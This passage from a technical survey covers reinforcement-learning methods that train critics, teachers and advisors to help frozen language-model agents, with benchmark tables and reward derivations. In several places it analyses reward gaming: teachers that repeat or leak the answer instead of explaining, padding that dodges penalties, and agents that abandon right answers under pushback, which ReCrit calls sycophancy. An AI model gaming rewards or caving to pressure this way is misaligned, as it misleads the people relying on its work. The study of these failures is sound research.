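| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH verdicts | AQuA accuracy | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Stage one only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage two only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Both, without the verdict terms in stage two | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
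| Both, with $r_\Delta$ in stage two | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Both, with $r_{\text{correction}}$ in stage two | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

The fifth row gives a rough idea of the noise. Replacing $r_{\text{refine}}$ with $r_\Delta$ shouldn't change the average update, yet accuracy on AQuA fell by 2.8 points. The other changes lowered it by 2.0 to 3.2 points, so AQuA accuracy is weak evidence of which part matters. The larger MATH test gives clearer evidence for stage two, since adding it to stage one raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Adding stage one to stage two raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, probably because stage two also contains a verdict reward.

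When the verdict terms were dropped from stage two, verdict accuracy on AQuA fell from 68.2% after stage one to 61.6%, about where the supervised critic started. On MATH it fell by only one point. Rewarding only the revision can therefore undo what the critic has learned about judging answers, though the extent varies between tests.

An accurate verdict isn't enough by itself to improve the agent's answers much. Stage one raised verdict accuracy on MATH by 12 points over the supervised critic, but raised the agent's accuracy after revision by only 1.7. To separate the effect of advice from that of verdicts, Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with a perfect checker deciding which answers were wrong. With the checker, the agent scored 63.1% on MATH using the 7B Critique-RL critic and 57.6% using the CTRL critic, so Critique-RL's advice was better too. On AQuA, the checker raised Critique-RL's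 score from 65.7% to 78.3%, which means inaccurate verdicts had still been lowering the agent's accuracy by more than 12 points.

The same scheme can train a critic to predict graded scores. For news summaries, the critic predicted a score from 1 to 10, and its verdict reward fell as the prediction moved away from a reward model's score. Its average error dropped from 2.77 to 0.98. The reward model's rating of the summaries, on a different scale, rose from 19.69 to 20.81 with the trained critic, compared with 19.94 with an untrained one. These results don't show that human readers would prefer the summaries, because the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the test scores.

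### Training the agent directly instead

An alternative is to train the primary agent directly. On MATH with the 7B model, ordinary reinforcement learning on the agent's answers reached 49.78% accuracy, compared with 58.40% for the frozen agent with its trained critic. But the system with the critic generates three texts per problem: an answer, a critique and a revision. A majority vote among three answers from the directly trained agent raised its accuracy to 52.39%, and a vote among twelve raised it to 56.75%, still below the frozen agent with its critic.

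SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its own first attempt, came closer. It reached 56.52%, only 1.88 points behind the separate critic, and needs one model instead of two. Its verdicts were less accurate (72.51% against 85.20%). The comparison covers one dataset and one model size, so it is weak evidence for preferring a separate critic on accuracy alone.

A separate critic can also be reused with a different agent, but the benefit may be small. Pairing the 7B critic with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%, compared with 79.4% for CTRL's critic.

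### RefCritic's two rewards

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang et al., 2025) combined the two kinds of reward in July 2025, three months before Critique-RL. It addressed the opposite problem, a critic whose verdicts were fairly accurate but whose advice was unhelpful. After supervised training, a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B judged answers to AIME 2025 problems with 80.6% accuracy, up from 51.8% when the untrained model judged its own answers. Yet revision raised the agent's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Tang and colleagues found that the critic often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning, and that its suggestions were vague.

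Their reward for one critique is

$$R = R_j + \lambda R_r.$$

The judgement reward $R_j$ is 1 for an accurate verdict and 0 otherwise. The refinement reward $R_r$ is the fraction of right answers among eight revisions, but the critic receives it only when the first answer was wrong and the verdict was "incorrect", so it gets no reward for rejecting a right answer that stays right after revision. In the earlier example, approving would give the higher expected reward when the answer has at least a 55% chance of being right, which is close to the unbiased threshold of 50%.

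Tang and colleagues also kept at most two answers to each problem, one right and one wrong, which discouraged the critic from giving every answer the same verdict. They trained with GRPO for 600 steps with $\lambda = 0$, which required no revisions, and then for another 300 with $\lambda = 1$. As in Critique-RL, they began with the reward that takes less compute and added the more compute-intensive one later.

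At test time, the agent revises only the answers that the critic rejects. The table shows the agent's accuracy after one round, in percent, with Qwen2.5-14B as the base for both models.

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward, first phase | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
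| Verdict reward, both phases | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The verdict reward alone produced more than three quarters of the improvement on each test, and adding the refinement reward gained another 1.3 to 2.1 points. The supervised critic's accurate verdicts, by contrast, hardly helped. One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning also changed how the critic reached its verdicts. The average critique grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 by the end of training, and a critic that works through a solution in detail is more likely to find an error the agent can fix.

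With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a stronger reasoning model, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 49.1% to 56.3%. The refinement phase contributed 1.2 points of that gain but slightly lowered the score on the other two tests. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so small differences between critics may not carry over to other problems.

The critic's verdicts can also be used to filter answers before a majority vote. With 64 answers per AIME 2025 problem, discarding those the critic rejected raised the reasoning model's voting accuracy from 62.0% to 68.1%. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose only from 23.3% to 24.4%. These gains depend entirely on the critic's verdicts, because the filtering doesn't use its advice.

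ProcessBench tests whether a critic can identify the step where a solution goes wrong. Its score is the harmonic mean of performance on correct and incorrect solutions. RefCritic scored 68.0 with the Qwen2.5 base and 77.1 with the reasoning model, up from 49.7 and 68.8 for the untrained models. It was trained without labels for individual steps, though another model extracted the step number from each critique. The researchers tested only the finished critics, so it isn't clear which of the two rewards caused the improvement.

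Later work applies similar rewards outside mathematics. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for sarcasm detection in posts that combine images and text. One reward encourages the critic to score right answers high and wrong ones low, and the critic receives a second reward only when its feedback improves a frozen agent's revision. In web-page generation, *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) compared critics trained with only one of the two kinds of reward. Rewarding accurate verdicts worked better on one benchmark and rewarding helpful feedback on the other, but the full method, which trains the verdict first, did better than both.

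### ReCrit trains the model that receives the criticism

The harm from an inaccurate verdict depends partly on whether the primary agent follows it. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the primary agent, and it has no trained critic. The agent answers a scientific question, receives a fixed message, and then answers again. The message challenges the answer, asks for a check or expresses support. One reads, "Can you verify your reasoning? I want to make sure nothing was overlooked." The messages contain no information about the solution, so the agent has to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

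The reward depends on the transition:

| Transition | Name in ReCrit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right to right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Right to wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |
| Wrong to wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

Once the agent has given its first answer, only two of these outcomes are possible. If that answer was right, the reward is 1.6 higher for keeping it than for ruining it. If it was wrong, the reward is 1.1 higher for repairing it than for leaving it wrong. The weights therefore favour keeping an answer when the chances of repairing and ruining it are equal.

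The next table gives average results for Qwen3.5-9B on chemistry, biology and earth science questions. Each row adds one component to the row above, and every figure is a percentage of all questions.

| Version | Right after feedback | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.40 | 2.78 | 2.68 |
| Final-answer reward | 45.03 | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| Four-transition reward | 50.12 | 7.54 | 3.33 |
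| Calibrated weights | 51.24 | 7.27 | 2.17 |
| More weight on the second answer | 53.00 | 8.11 | 1.68 |
| Separate finalisation model | 55.59 | 13.54 | 4.58 |

Rewarding the final answer made the agent repair more wrong answers but also ruin more right ones, and the effects nearly cancelled out. Calibrating the weights cut the share of ruined answers by about a third and raised accuracy by 1.1 points, though it also slightly reduced repairs. In a separate test, raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.48% to 5.09%, but at 0.4 repairs fell sharply and the agent ruined more right answers.

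The reward looks less effective in the last row, which adds the finalisation model, a second model of the same size that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. It added 2.6 points of accuracy but raised the share of ruined answers from 1.68% to 4.58%, above the untrained agent's 2.68%. The complete system is still more accurate than the untrained agent because it repairs many more wrong answers.

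A critic trained with ReCrit's weights would still need a verdict reward. In the first example, the weights total 34.2 for the cautious critic and 31.2 for the alert one, even though the alert critic's verdicts are more accurate. The four transitions record only what happened to the answer, and a wrong answer can stay wrong whether the critic approves or rejects it.

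## Measuring how much the student improved

ReCrit's four transitions record how a single answer changed. They measure a teacher's effect only roughly, because a language model that solves a problem on one attempt can fail on the next. The teacher changes the student's chance of success, which researchers can't observe directly. They estimate it by having the student attempt the problem many times, or they look at the probabilities the student assigns to a known solution.

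### Success with help and without it

Let $p_0(x)$ be the student's chance of solving problem $x$ alone, and $p(x,m)$ its chance after reading the teacher's message $m$. The improvement reward is the difference between them:

$$\Delta(x,m) = p(x,m) - p_0(x).$$

A student that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, however good the teaching. The normalised gain allows for this by dividing the improvement by the headroom, the largest improvement that was possible:

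$$g(x,m) = \frac{p(x,m) - p_0(x)}{1 - p_0(x)}.$$

The measure comes from education, where $p_0$ is the pre-test score and $p$ is the post-test score. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) cites studies from 2016 and 2019 that used normalised learning gains as the reward when training tutoring software for human students. It also criticises such hand-designed rewards as poorly adapted to the different ways students learn. The teaching systems Sherpa and Eduardo use measures of this kind with language models as the students.

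| Alone | With help | Improvement | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| 80% | 90% | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 80% | 70% | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 85% | −0.10 | −2.00 |

The first two students each closed half of their remaining gap, so they have the same normalised gain. The gain can never exceed 1, but it can fall far below −1 if a student who was already nearly perfect gets worse. When the gain is averaged over many problems, a few such losses can outweigh many improvements.

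### When subtracting the unaided score changes nothing

If the student is frozen, $p_0(x)$ is a fixed number for each problem. No message can change it. Suppose the teacher writes $G$ messages about one problem and message $i$ leads to an aided score of $R_i$. As with critiques, subtracting the unaided score $b$ from every reward leaves the differences within the group unchanged:

$$(R_i - b) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - b) = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j.$$

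The standard deviation doesn't change either, so GRPO computes the same advantages. For instance, a student might score 0.40 alone and 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25 with four different messages. The improvements are 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 and −0.15. The scores and the improvements both give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

The result doesn't depend on groups. Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, state the general identity behind it. For a teacher $\pi_\theta$ and any number $b(x)$ that doesn't depend on the message,

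$$\sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Without a group average to compare against, the unaided score can still serve as the baseline that reduces noise.

Normalised gain makes no difference to standard GRPO either. Dividing every improvement by $1-b$ stretches the deviations and the standard deviation by the same factor, and the two cancel. (The small constant that implementations add to the denominator leaves a negligible remainder.)

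The baseline cancels only if it is the same for every message in a group. When a program measures the unaided score once per problem, any error in that measurement cancels too. Drawing fresh unaided attempts for each message gives each baseline a different error, which adds noise to the comparison. If the student succeeds about as often with help as without, this doubles the variance of each reward for no benefit.

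### When it does matter

A fixed penalty can stop the baseline from canceling, depending on how the program applies it. Suppose a check sets the reward to 0 whenever a message contains the answer. The student scores 70% alone, and a confusing message that doesn't contain the answer lowers that to 60%. If the reward is the raw score, the confusing message gets 0.6, which is more than the 0 for a message that contains the answer. If the reward is the improvement, the confusing message gets −0.1, which is less than 0, so training would make messages that contain the answer more likely. Replacing the reward with −1 instead of 0 avoids this reversal. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward, rather than replacing it, lets the baseline cancel as before.

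The choice of measure also affects how much each problem counts. If the algorithm doesn't divide advantages by each group's standard deviation, the normalised gain multiplies a problem's advantages by $1/(1-b)$. A problem that the student solves 90% of the time without help then gets ten times the weight of one it never solves. This weighting might suit a teacher meant to improve skills the student has nearly mastered, but it is an odd choice for one meant to help with hard problems.

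The unaided score can also be used to select problems, which changes the training data. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a fixed language model reads a student's recent attempts at a task and writes instructions for it. The student, which is in training, receives the instructions only on tasks where its unaided success rate is below a threshold.

When the student is also learning, the baseline $p_0$ still cancels from the teacher's update as long as one snapshot of the student scores the whole group. It stops cancelling if the update can change $p_0$, for example because the teacher and student share weights. The gradient of the improvement is then $\nabla p - \nabla p_0$, so lowering the unaided score from 40% to 30% would count as much as raising the aided score from 60% to 70%. Training on this gradient could make the student worse at working without the teacher.

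When a series of lessons changes the student's weights, each lesson can be rewarded by how much the student improves on the same test. The rewards then add up to the last score minus the first. Rewarding only the final lesson's improvement would favour a teacher that keeps the student ignorant until then.

### How much sixteen attempts can show

If a student has probability $p$ of solving a problem, its success rate over $K$ independent attempts has a standard error of

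$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. For 16 attempts, it is 12.5 percentage points at $p = 0.5$, 10 points at 0.2 or 0.8, and 7.5 points at 0.9. The improvement is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is larger, about 17.7 points when both probabilities are near 0.5. Reducing that to 5 points would take 200 attempts with help and 200 without.

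Results on a single problem are weak evidence of whether a message helped, but an average over many problems is much more precise. With 500 problems, each attempted 16 times with a message and 16 times without, the standard error of the average improvement is at most about 0.8 percentage points. This covers only the randomness in the student's answers, and a different set of problems could still give a different result.

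Training needs less precision than evaluation because it combines many noisy comparisons. In the earlier example, the primary agent has a 60% chance of success after one critique and a 20% chance after the other. One attempt after each critique ranks them correctly 48% of the time, while 16 attempts after each rank them correctly about 99% of the time. Critiques whose success rates differ by only a few percentage points remain hard to tell apart.

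The normalised gain is less reliable because its denominator is also an estimate. A student whose true success rate is 90% with or without help might solve the problem in 14 of 16 attempts alone and 15 of 16 after reading a useless message. That one extra correct answer gives an estimated gain of 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. The same student will get all 16 unaided attempts right 18.5% of the time, which makes the denominator zero and the gain undefined.

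Selecting problems by a noisy pre-test can make a student appear to improve when it hasn't. A student with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 18.5% of the time. If researchers select such problems because the student failed all 16 attempts, its measured success rate on them will rise from zero to about 10% at the next test without any teaching. Measuring the baseline with fresh unaided attempts after the selection removes this false improvement.

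### WST

Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, used the improvement reward to train a teacher that was weaker than its student. The teacher reads a question and writes instructions, and the student reads both and answers. For question $i$ the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(m_{ik}) - s_i,$$

where $g(m_{ik})$ is the score of the student's $k$-th answer and $s_i$ is its average score over ten answers without instructions. They trained with GRPO. If each group held instructions for a single question, as is standard, then $s_i$ cancelled and the updates would have been the same without it. It does make the reward easier to read, since a positive number means that the instructions helped.

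For mathematics, the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and the main student had 7 billion parameters. They were tested on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and each reward was an average over ten answers the student gave with the teacher's help. Ge and colleagues also tried to make answers more helpful and less harmful on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant responses, using a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. Two reward models scored a single answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reward weighted the scores equally. A 7B Gemma model and an 8B Llama 3 model were additional students.

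In August 2025, Ge and colleagues reported relative gains of 98% on MATH-500, 45% on GSM8K and 134% on HH-RLHF. They don't specify in the text which student or comparison each figure describes. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a 98% relative gain in accuracy requires a starting accuracy of about 50% or lower. The HH-RLHF figure is harder to interpret because reward-model scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score would change the percentage without changing any answer.

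The comparisons between teachers are more informative. Except with the Qwen student on GSM8K, the trained teacher beat all the alternatives, including worked examples in the student's prompt, the same small teacher without training, and much larger untrained teachers. The untrained small teachers didn't improve the Qwen students. Instructions from OpenAI's much stronger model slightly lowered scores on GSM8K and HH-RLHF, so a model that is better at a task isn't necessarily better at giving instructions for it.

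The 1.5B teacher can solve some mathematics problems itself, and it would get the same reward for including its solution as for giving useful instructions. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which it did.

### Scoring an explanation by the student's probabilities

Sampling fails to measure improvement when a problem is far too hard for the student. If a good explanation raises the student's chance of success from one in a million to one in ten thousand, sixteen attempts will almost certainly all fail either way. But the student's token probabilities would show the hundredfold increase.

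*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, June 2025) builds a reward from these probabilities. The teacher reads a question $q$ and its solution $s$, then writes an explanation $t$ that leads from $q$ to $s$. A program places the explanation between the question and the solution, formatted as the student's own reasoning. The student then processes this text without generating any of its own, which yields the probability it assigns to each token.

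The first part of the reward measures how likely the student finds the solution after the explanation:

$$r^{\text{SS}} = \operatorname{avg}_k \log \pi_s(s_k \mid q, t, s_{<k}) + \alpha \min_k \log \pi_s(s_k \mid q, t, s_{<k}).$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the student, $s_k$ is the $k$-th token of the solution, and $s_{<k}$ is everything before it. The logarithm is 0 when the student assigns a token probability 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls.

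The second part measures how far each step of the explanation departs from what the student would have expected without seeing the solution. At token $j$ of the explanation, let $D_j$ be the KL divergence from the student's probabilities, given only the question and the explanation so far, to the teacher's, given the solution as well. Then

$$r^{\text{KL}} = \operatorname{avg}_j D_j + \alpha \max_j D_j, \qquad r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}.$$

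Cetin and colleagues set $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, which made the components roughly equal in size at the start of training. Small changes to these values had little effect on how the reward ranked explanations. The researchers also subtracted 1 from the reward if an explanation was in the wrong format or too long.

The averages keep long texts from scoring differently just because they have more tokens, but they also dilute a single difficult step. In a 1,000-token solution, the average gives the least likely token a weight of 0.001. The minimum term adds 0.01 to that weight, making it eleven times as large. The maximum term does the same for the most surprising step of the explanation.

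These terms discourage a teacher from giving away the answer. Suppose the solution and explanation are each 100 tokens long, and the student gives the one token containing the answer a probability of 0.1% and is certain of every other token. If the explanation states the answer, the student becomes almost certain of that token in the solution too, so its log-probability rises by 6.9. This adds 0.069 to the reward through the average and another 0.069 through the minimum term, for a total of 0.138. But the student found the answer just as unlikely when it appeared in the explanation. If the teacher was certain to write it there, $D_j$ is also 6.9 at that token, and the penalty is 3 × 0.138, or about 0.41.

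If the explanation is padded to 5,000 tokens, the penalty without the minimum and maximum terms shrinks to 0.004 while the gain is still 0.069, so the disclosure would increase the total reward. With both terms, the penalty is 0.21, which exceeds the gain of 0.14.

The reward doesn't subtract the probability the student assigns to the solution without an explanation. That probability is the same for every explanation of a problem, so GRPO would cancel it out. The student also adds no sampling noise, and scoring takes little time, since more than 90% of training time is spent generating text.

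However, the method needs the student's token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models that return only text. It also measures the probability of one particular written solution, so a student that would have reached the right answer with different wording gets no credit. Many of the tokens in a written solution belong to routine phrases, and their probabilities are weak evidence of whether the student understands the problem.

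### From explanations to a trained student

Cetin and colleagues froze the student only while training the teacher. They wanted explanations that other models could learn from, so they then fine-tuned new students on the teacher's explanations. These students keep what they learn and see no explanations at test time.

The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, with 64 explanations in each group. The main comparison was with explanations of the same problems written by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, and edited by the company Bespoke Labs using another model. The table gives the fine-tuned students' accuracy in percent. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

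| Student | Source of explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (not fine-tuned) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1, edited | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B teacher, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B teacher, no KL term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B teacher, no minimum or maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
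| Qwen2.5-32B | None (not fine-tuned) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1, edited | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7B teacher, full reward | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

Removing the KL term had by far the largest effect. The teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it, and students trained on its output did worse than the model they started from. The right solution can therefore be highly probable even when the teaching is bad. Removing the minimum and maximum terms made explanations almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's and full of repeated steps, but lowered the students' scores by only 2.1 points.

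The lead over DeepSeek-R1's explanations is less certain. Each student answered the 30 AIME problems only once, so each 3.3-point difference there is a single problem. The lead was wider when students trained on only 1,000 explanations (47.4% against 42.4% for the 7B student, and 71.4% against 65.6% for the 32B one). On programming problems, the 7B student did slightly better with DeepSeek-R1's explanations (36.1% against 34.6%).

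Before reinforcement learning, the small teacher trained briefly on explanations from DeepSeek-R1. The student that supplied its reward had also trained on them. So the experiment doesn't show that a 7B model can learn to teach this well without a stronger model's examples. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge this initial dependence as a limitation.

The researchers also tested whether the reward predicts what students learn. Before its reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for each problem. The researchers ranked them by reward and built 16 training sets, one for each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked sets did better, with a correlation above 0.89. The top-ranked set alone produced 90% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1's explanations did, which suggests that much of the final result could come from choosing among explanations the teacher could already write.

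The students were also a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. After that further training, the 7B student averaged 50.5%, compared with 48.3% for the one that began with DeepSeek-R1's explanations and 40.8% for one that began with neither set of explanations. Most of the difference existed before the further training, since it added only about one point to the first student's score.

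In a separate test, the teacher explained solutions to Countdown, a game it had not trained on in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Students fine-tuned on those explanations outperformed a model trained directly on the game by reinforcement learning. The teacher still needed a correct solution to each puzzle, which limits the approach to problems that have already been solved.

### Teachers that finish the student's work

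A teacher that sees the solution may still not help the student. Ardywibowo and colleagues tested self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The student writes an attempt and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token in it. Only the teacher sees privileged information, such as a reference answer or the details of a hidden test. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this lowered the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 5.2% to 2.8%. That was a single training run, but self-distillation also did worse than standard GRPO on MATH (61.2% against 68.4%), over three runs with a 0.6B model.

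Ardywibowo and colleagues suggest that the teacher takes shortcuts that the student can't follow, or becomes unreliable when it has to continue from the student's mistakes. *PIVOT* (2026) adds that even a correct solution can be too unlike the student's own writing to imitate easily. A student given only the beginning of a solution may learn to continue from it without learning to write that beginning itself.

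Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, trained the teacher to cope with the student's mistakes. They collected attempts by a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and cut them off partway through. A 4-billion-parameter teacher then continued each attempt without changing what the student had written. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. They used the reference answer only for checking, so the teacher never saw it and could not copy it.

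This reward measures whether the teacher can correctly continue the student's partial solution. Unlike the rewards in WST and Cetin and colleagues' method, it doesn't measure anything the student does after writing that partial solution. Training takes less compute because the student doesn't have to respond to each message, but a continuation could be correct and still not help the student.

Ma and colleagues therefore tested the effect on the student separately. They froze the teacher and used it for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each token. In some runs the teacher could also take over briefly during an attempt, which they call a handoff. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight mathematics benchmarks. The student scored 22.5% before training.

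| Teacher | Teacher from the start | Teacher from partial solutions | Student, no handoffs | Student, with handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 53.7 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.6 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| Trained on partial solutions | 60.2 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 47.7 |

Training the teacher on whole problems improved its own problem-solving by 3.8 points, but its students did no better. The teacher trained on partial solutions was 1.4 points worse at solving problems from scratch, but its students scored about 2 points higher. Its advantage was largest when 60% or 80% of the student's attempt was already in place, where there was more of the student's reasoning to work around.

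The gain with handoffs persisted across three random seeds, averaging 47.4% against 45.2% for the teacher trained on whole problems. The teacher trained with handoffs also helped a 0.6B student whose attempts it had never seen, raising its score from 9.3% to 30.8%, compared with 29.6% under the teacher trained on whole problems. The differences between the two teachers are small compared with the improvement from distillation itself, and all the models came from one family.

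In *PAST* (2026), the teacher reads the student's complete attempt and reference material about the task. This gives it more information than Ma and colleagues' teacher has, but brings back the risk that it will rely on information the student won't have.

### Pedagogical RL and the cost of cheating

*Pedagogical RL* (Chakraborty, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a separate work from TutorRL, addressed that risk. According to Ardywibowo and colleagues, its reward combines task success with a penalty for text to which the student assigns low probability. The penalty is sensitive to isolated tokens with very low probability. Cetin and colleagues' maximum term has a similar purpose.

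Adhinarta (2026), in *Good teachers don't cheat*, gives a mathematical account of why such a penalty can work. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the student's probability of writing response $y$ to problem $x$, and let $g(y \mid x, z)$ be the teacher's probability when it also sees privileged information $z$. In his simplified version, the teacher maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

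where $R$ is the reward for the response and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible teacher is

$$g^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The privileged information $z$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. It can help training find good responses, but the finished teacher's output no longer depends on it.

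For example, a student might have a 2% chance of writing a correct solution with reasoning and a 0.01% chance of writing only the correct answer. The reward is 1 for either response, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1. A teacher that always writes the bare answer has a KL penalty of 0.92 and a net reward of 0.08. One that always writes the reasoned solution has a penalty of 0.39 and a net reward of 0.61. The best teacher writes the reasoned solution about 99% of the time, because it keeps the student's 200-to-1 ratio between the two correct responses.

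Adhinarta notes that the optimum has this form even when $\beta$ is tiny. In practice, the size of $\beta$ probably matters a lot. With $\beta = 0.001$, the reasoned solution would score 0.996 and the bare answer 0.991, and noise in training could easily hide the difference.

A large $\beta$ keeps the teacher's explanations within the student's reach, but it also prevents the teacher from reliably demonstrating solutions to the hardest problems, because even the best teacher can't move far from what the student might have written. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 22,000. If the student's chance of writing any correct response is 0.001%, the best teacher is right only about 18% of the time, even though it can see the answer.

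Ardywibowo and colleagues reach a similar formula by asking when learning from a teacher's token probabilities moves the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the student's own results. One sufficient condition is that the teacher's probabilities equal the student's, reweighted towards tokens that lead to more success when the student writes the rest. Their method instead uses success when the teacher writes the rest, which is easier to measure. However, a step that works for a teacher with the answer may leave the student stuck.

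## Advising a frozen agent before and during a task

Cetin and colleagues' reward needs the student's token probabilities, and distillation needs access to the student's weights. Researchers have neither when the primary agent is available only through an API that accepts and returns text. They can still train an advisor with the loop used to train a critic, by sending the closed model several pieces of advice on one task and scoring its replies. The advisor writes new advice for every task, whereas developers usually write a prompt once and reuse it.

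### Hints from a small model

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, built an early version of this loop. They trained T5 models with at most 750 million parameters to write hints for ChatGPT and two other OpenAI models. For news summaries, the hint was a list of keywords to include. For a booking assistant, it was a short code for what the reply should do, such as asking which area the customer prefers. The T5 model first learned to copy hints taken from reference answers. The researchers then trained it with a version of PPO, using a reward based on ChatGPT's output and averaged over four replies to reduce noise.

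On MultiWOZ 2.0, a set of customer-service dialogues, hints raised ChatGPT's combined score from 68.4 to 82.8 after the supervised stage and 96.7 after reinforcement learning, with only 80 dialogues for training. Training on 800 dialogues raised the final score only to 99.6. The reward measured only how closely the wording matched a reference reply, but the benchmark's own measure of wording barely changed (10.5, 11.2 and 10.2). Nearly all the improvement came from offering suitable options and answering the customer's questions.

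A hint that carries little information helps much less. For arithmetic problems, the small model chose a phrase like "Let's think step by step" for each question. InstructGPT then solved 84.0% of 250 test problems, compared with 81.6% when every question used the best single phrase, a difference of six problems.

### Advisor Models

Asawa and colleagues removed the supervised stage and the fixed hint format. Their method, Advisor Models, first appeared in October 2025, and the figures here come from the 2026 conference version. The advisors were small Qwen models trained with GRPO. The main tests used three kinds of task that a general-purpose model is unlikely to have seen much of:

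- calculating a person's tax from the full filing instructions, with 75 problems for training and 25 for testing
- translating Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English
- fixing faults in one Python library in as few steps as possible

The researchers compared the advisor with GEPA, a method in which a language model reads samples of past attempts and repeatedly rewrites one reusable prompt. They allowed GEPA as many reward evaluations as the advisor used in training. They didn't run GEPA on the repair task.

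| Task and primary agent | No advisor | GEPA | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, GPT-4.1 mini (% correct) | 64.8 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (text overlap, out of 100) | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash (% fixed) | 61.2 | – | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash (steps) | 19.1 | – | 13.7 | 14.4 |

On the tax task, the advisor comments on the agent's first attempt, and the agent then tries again. GPT-4.1 mini also got a second attempt with the untrained advisor, so the second attempt alone can't explain the trained advisor's lead.

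The repair task shows how the reward settles a trade-off between speed and accuracy. An unresolved fault earns 0, and a fault resolved in $n$ steps, up to a limit of 40, earns

$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{40 - n}{40}.$$

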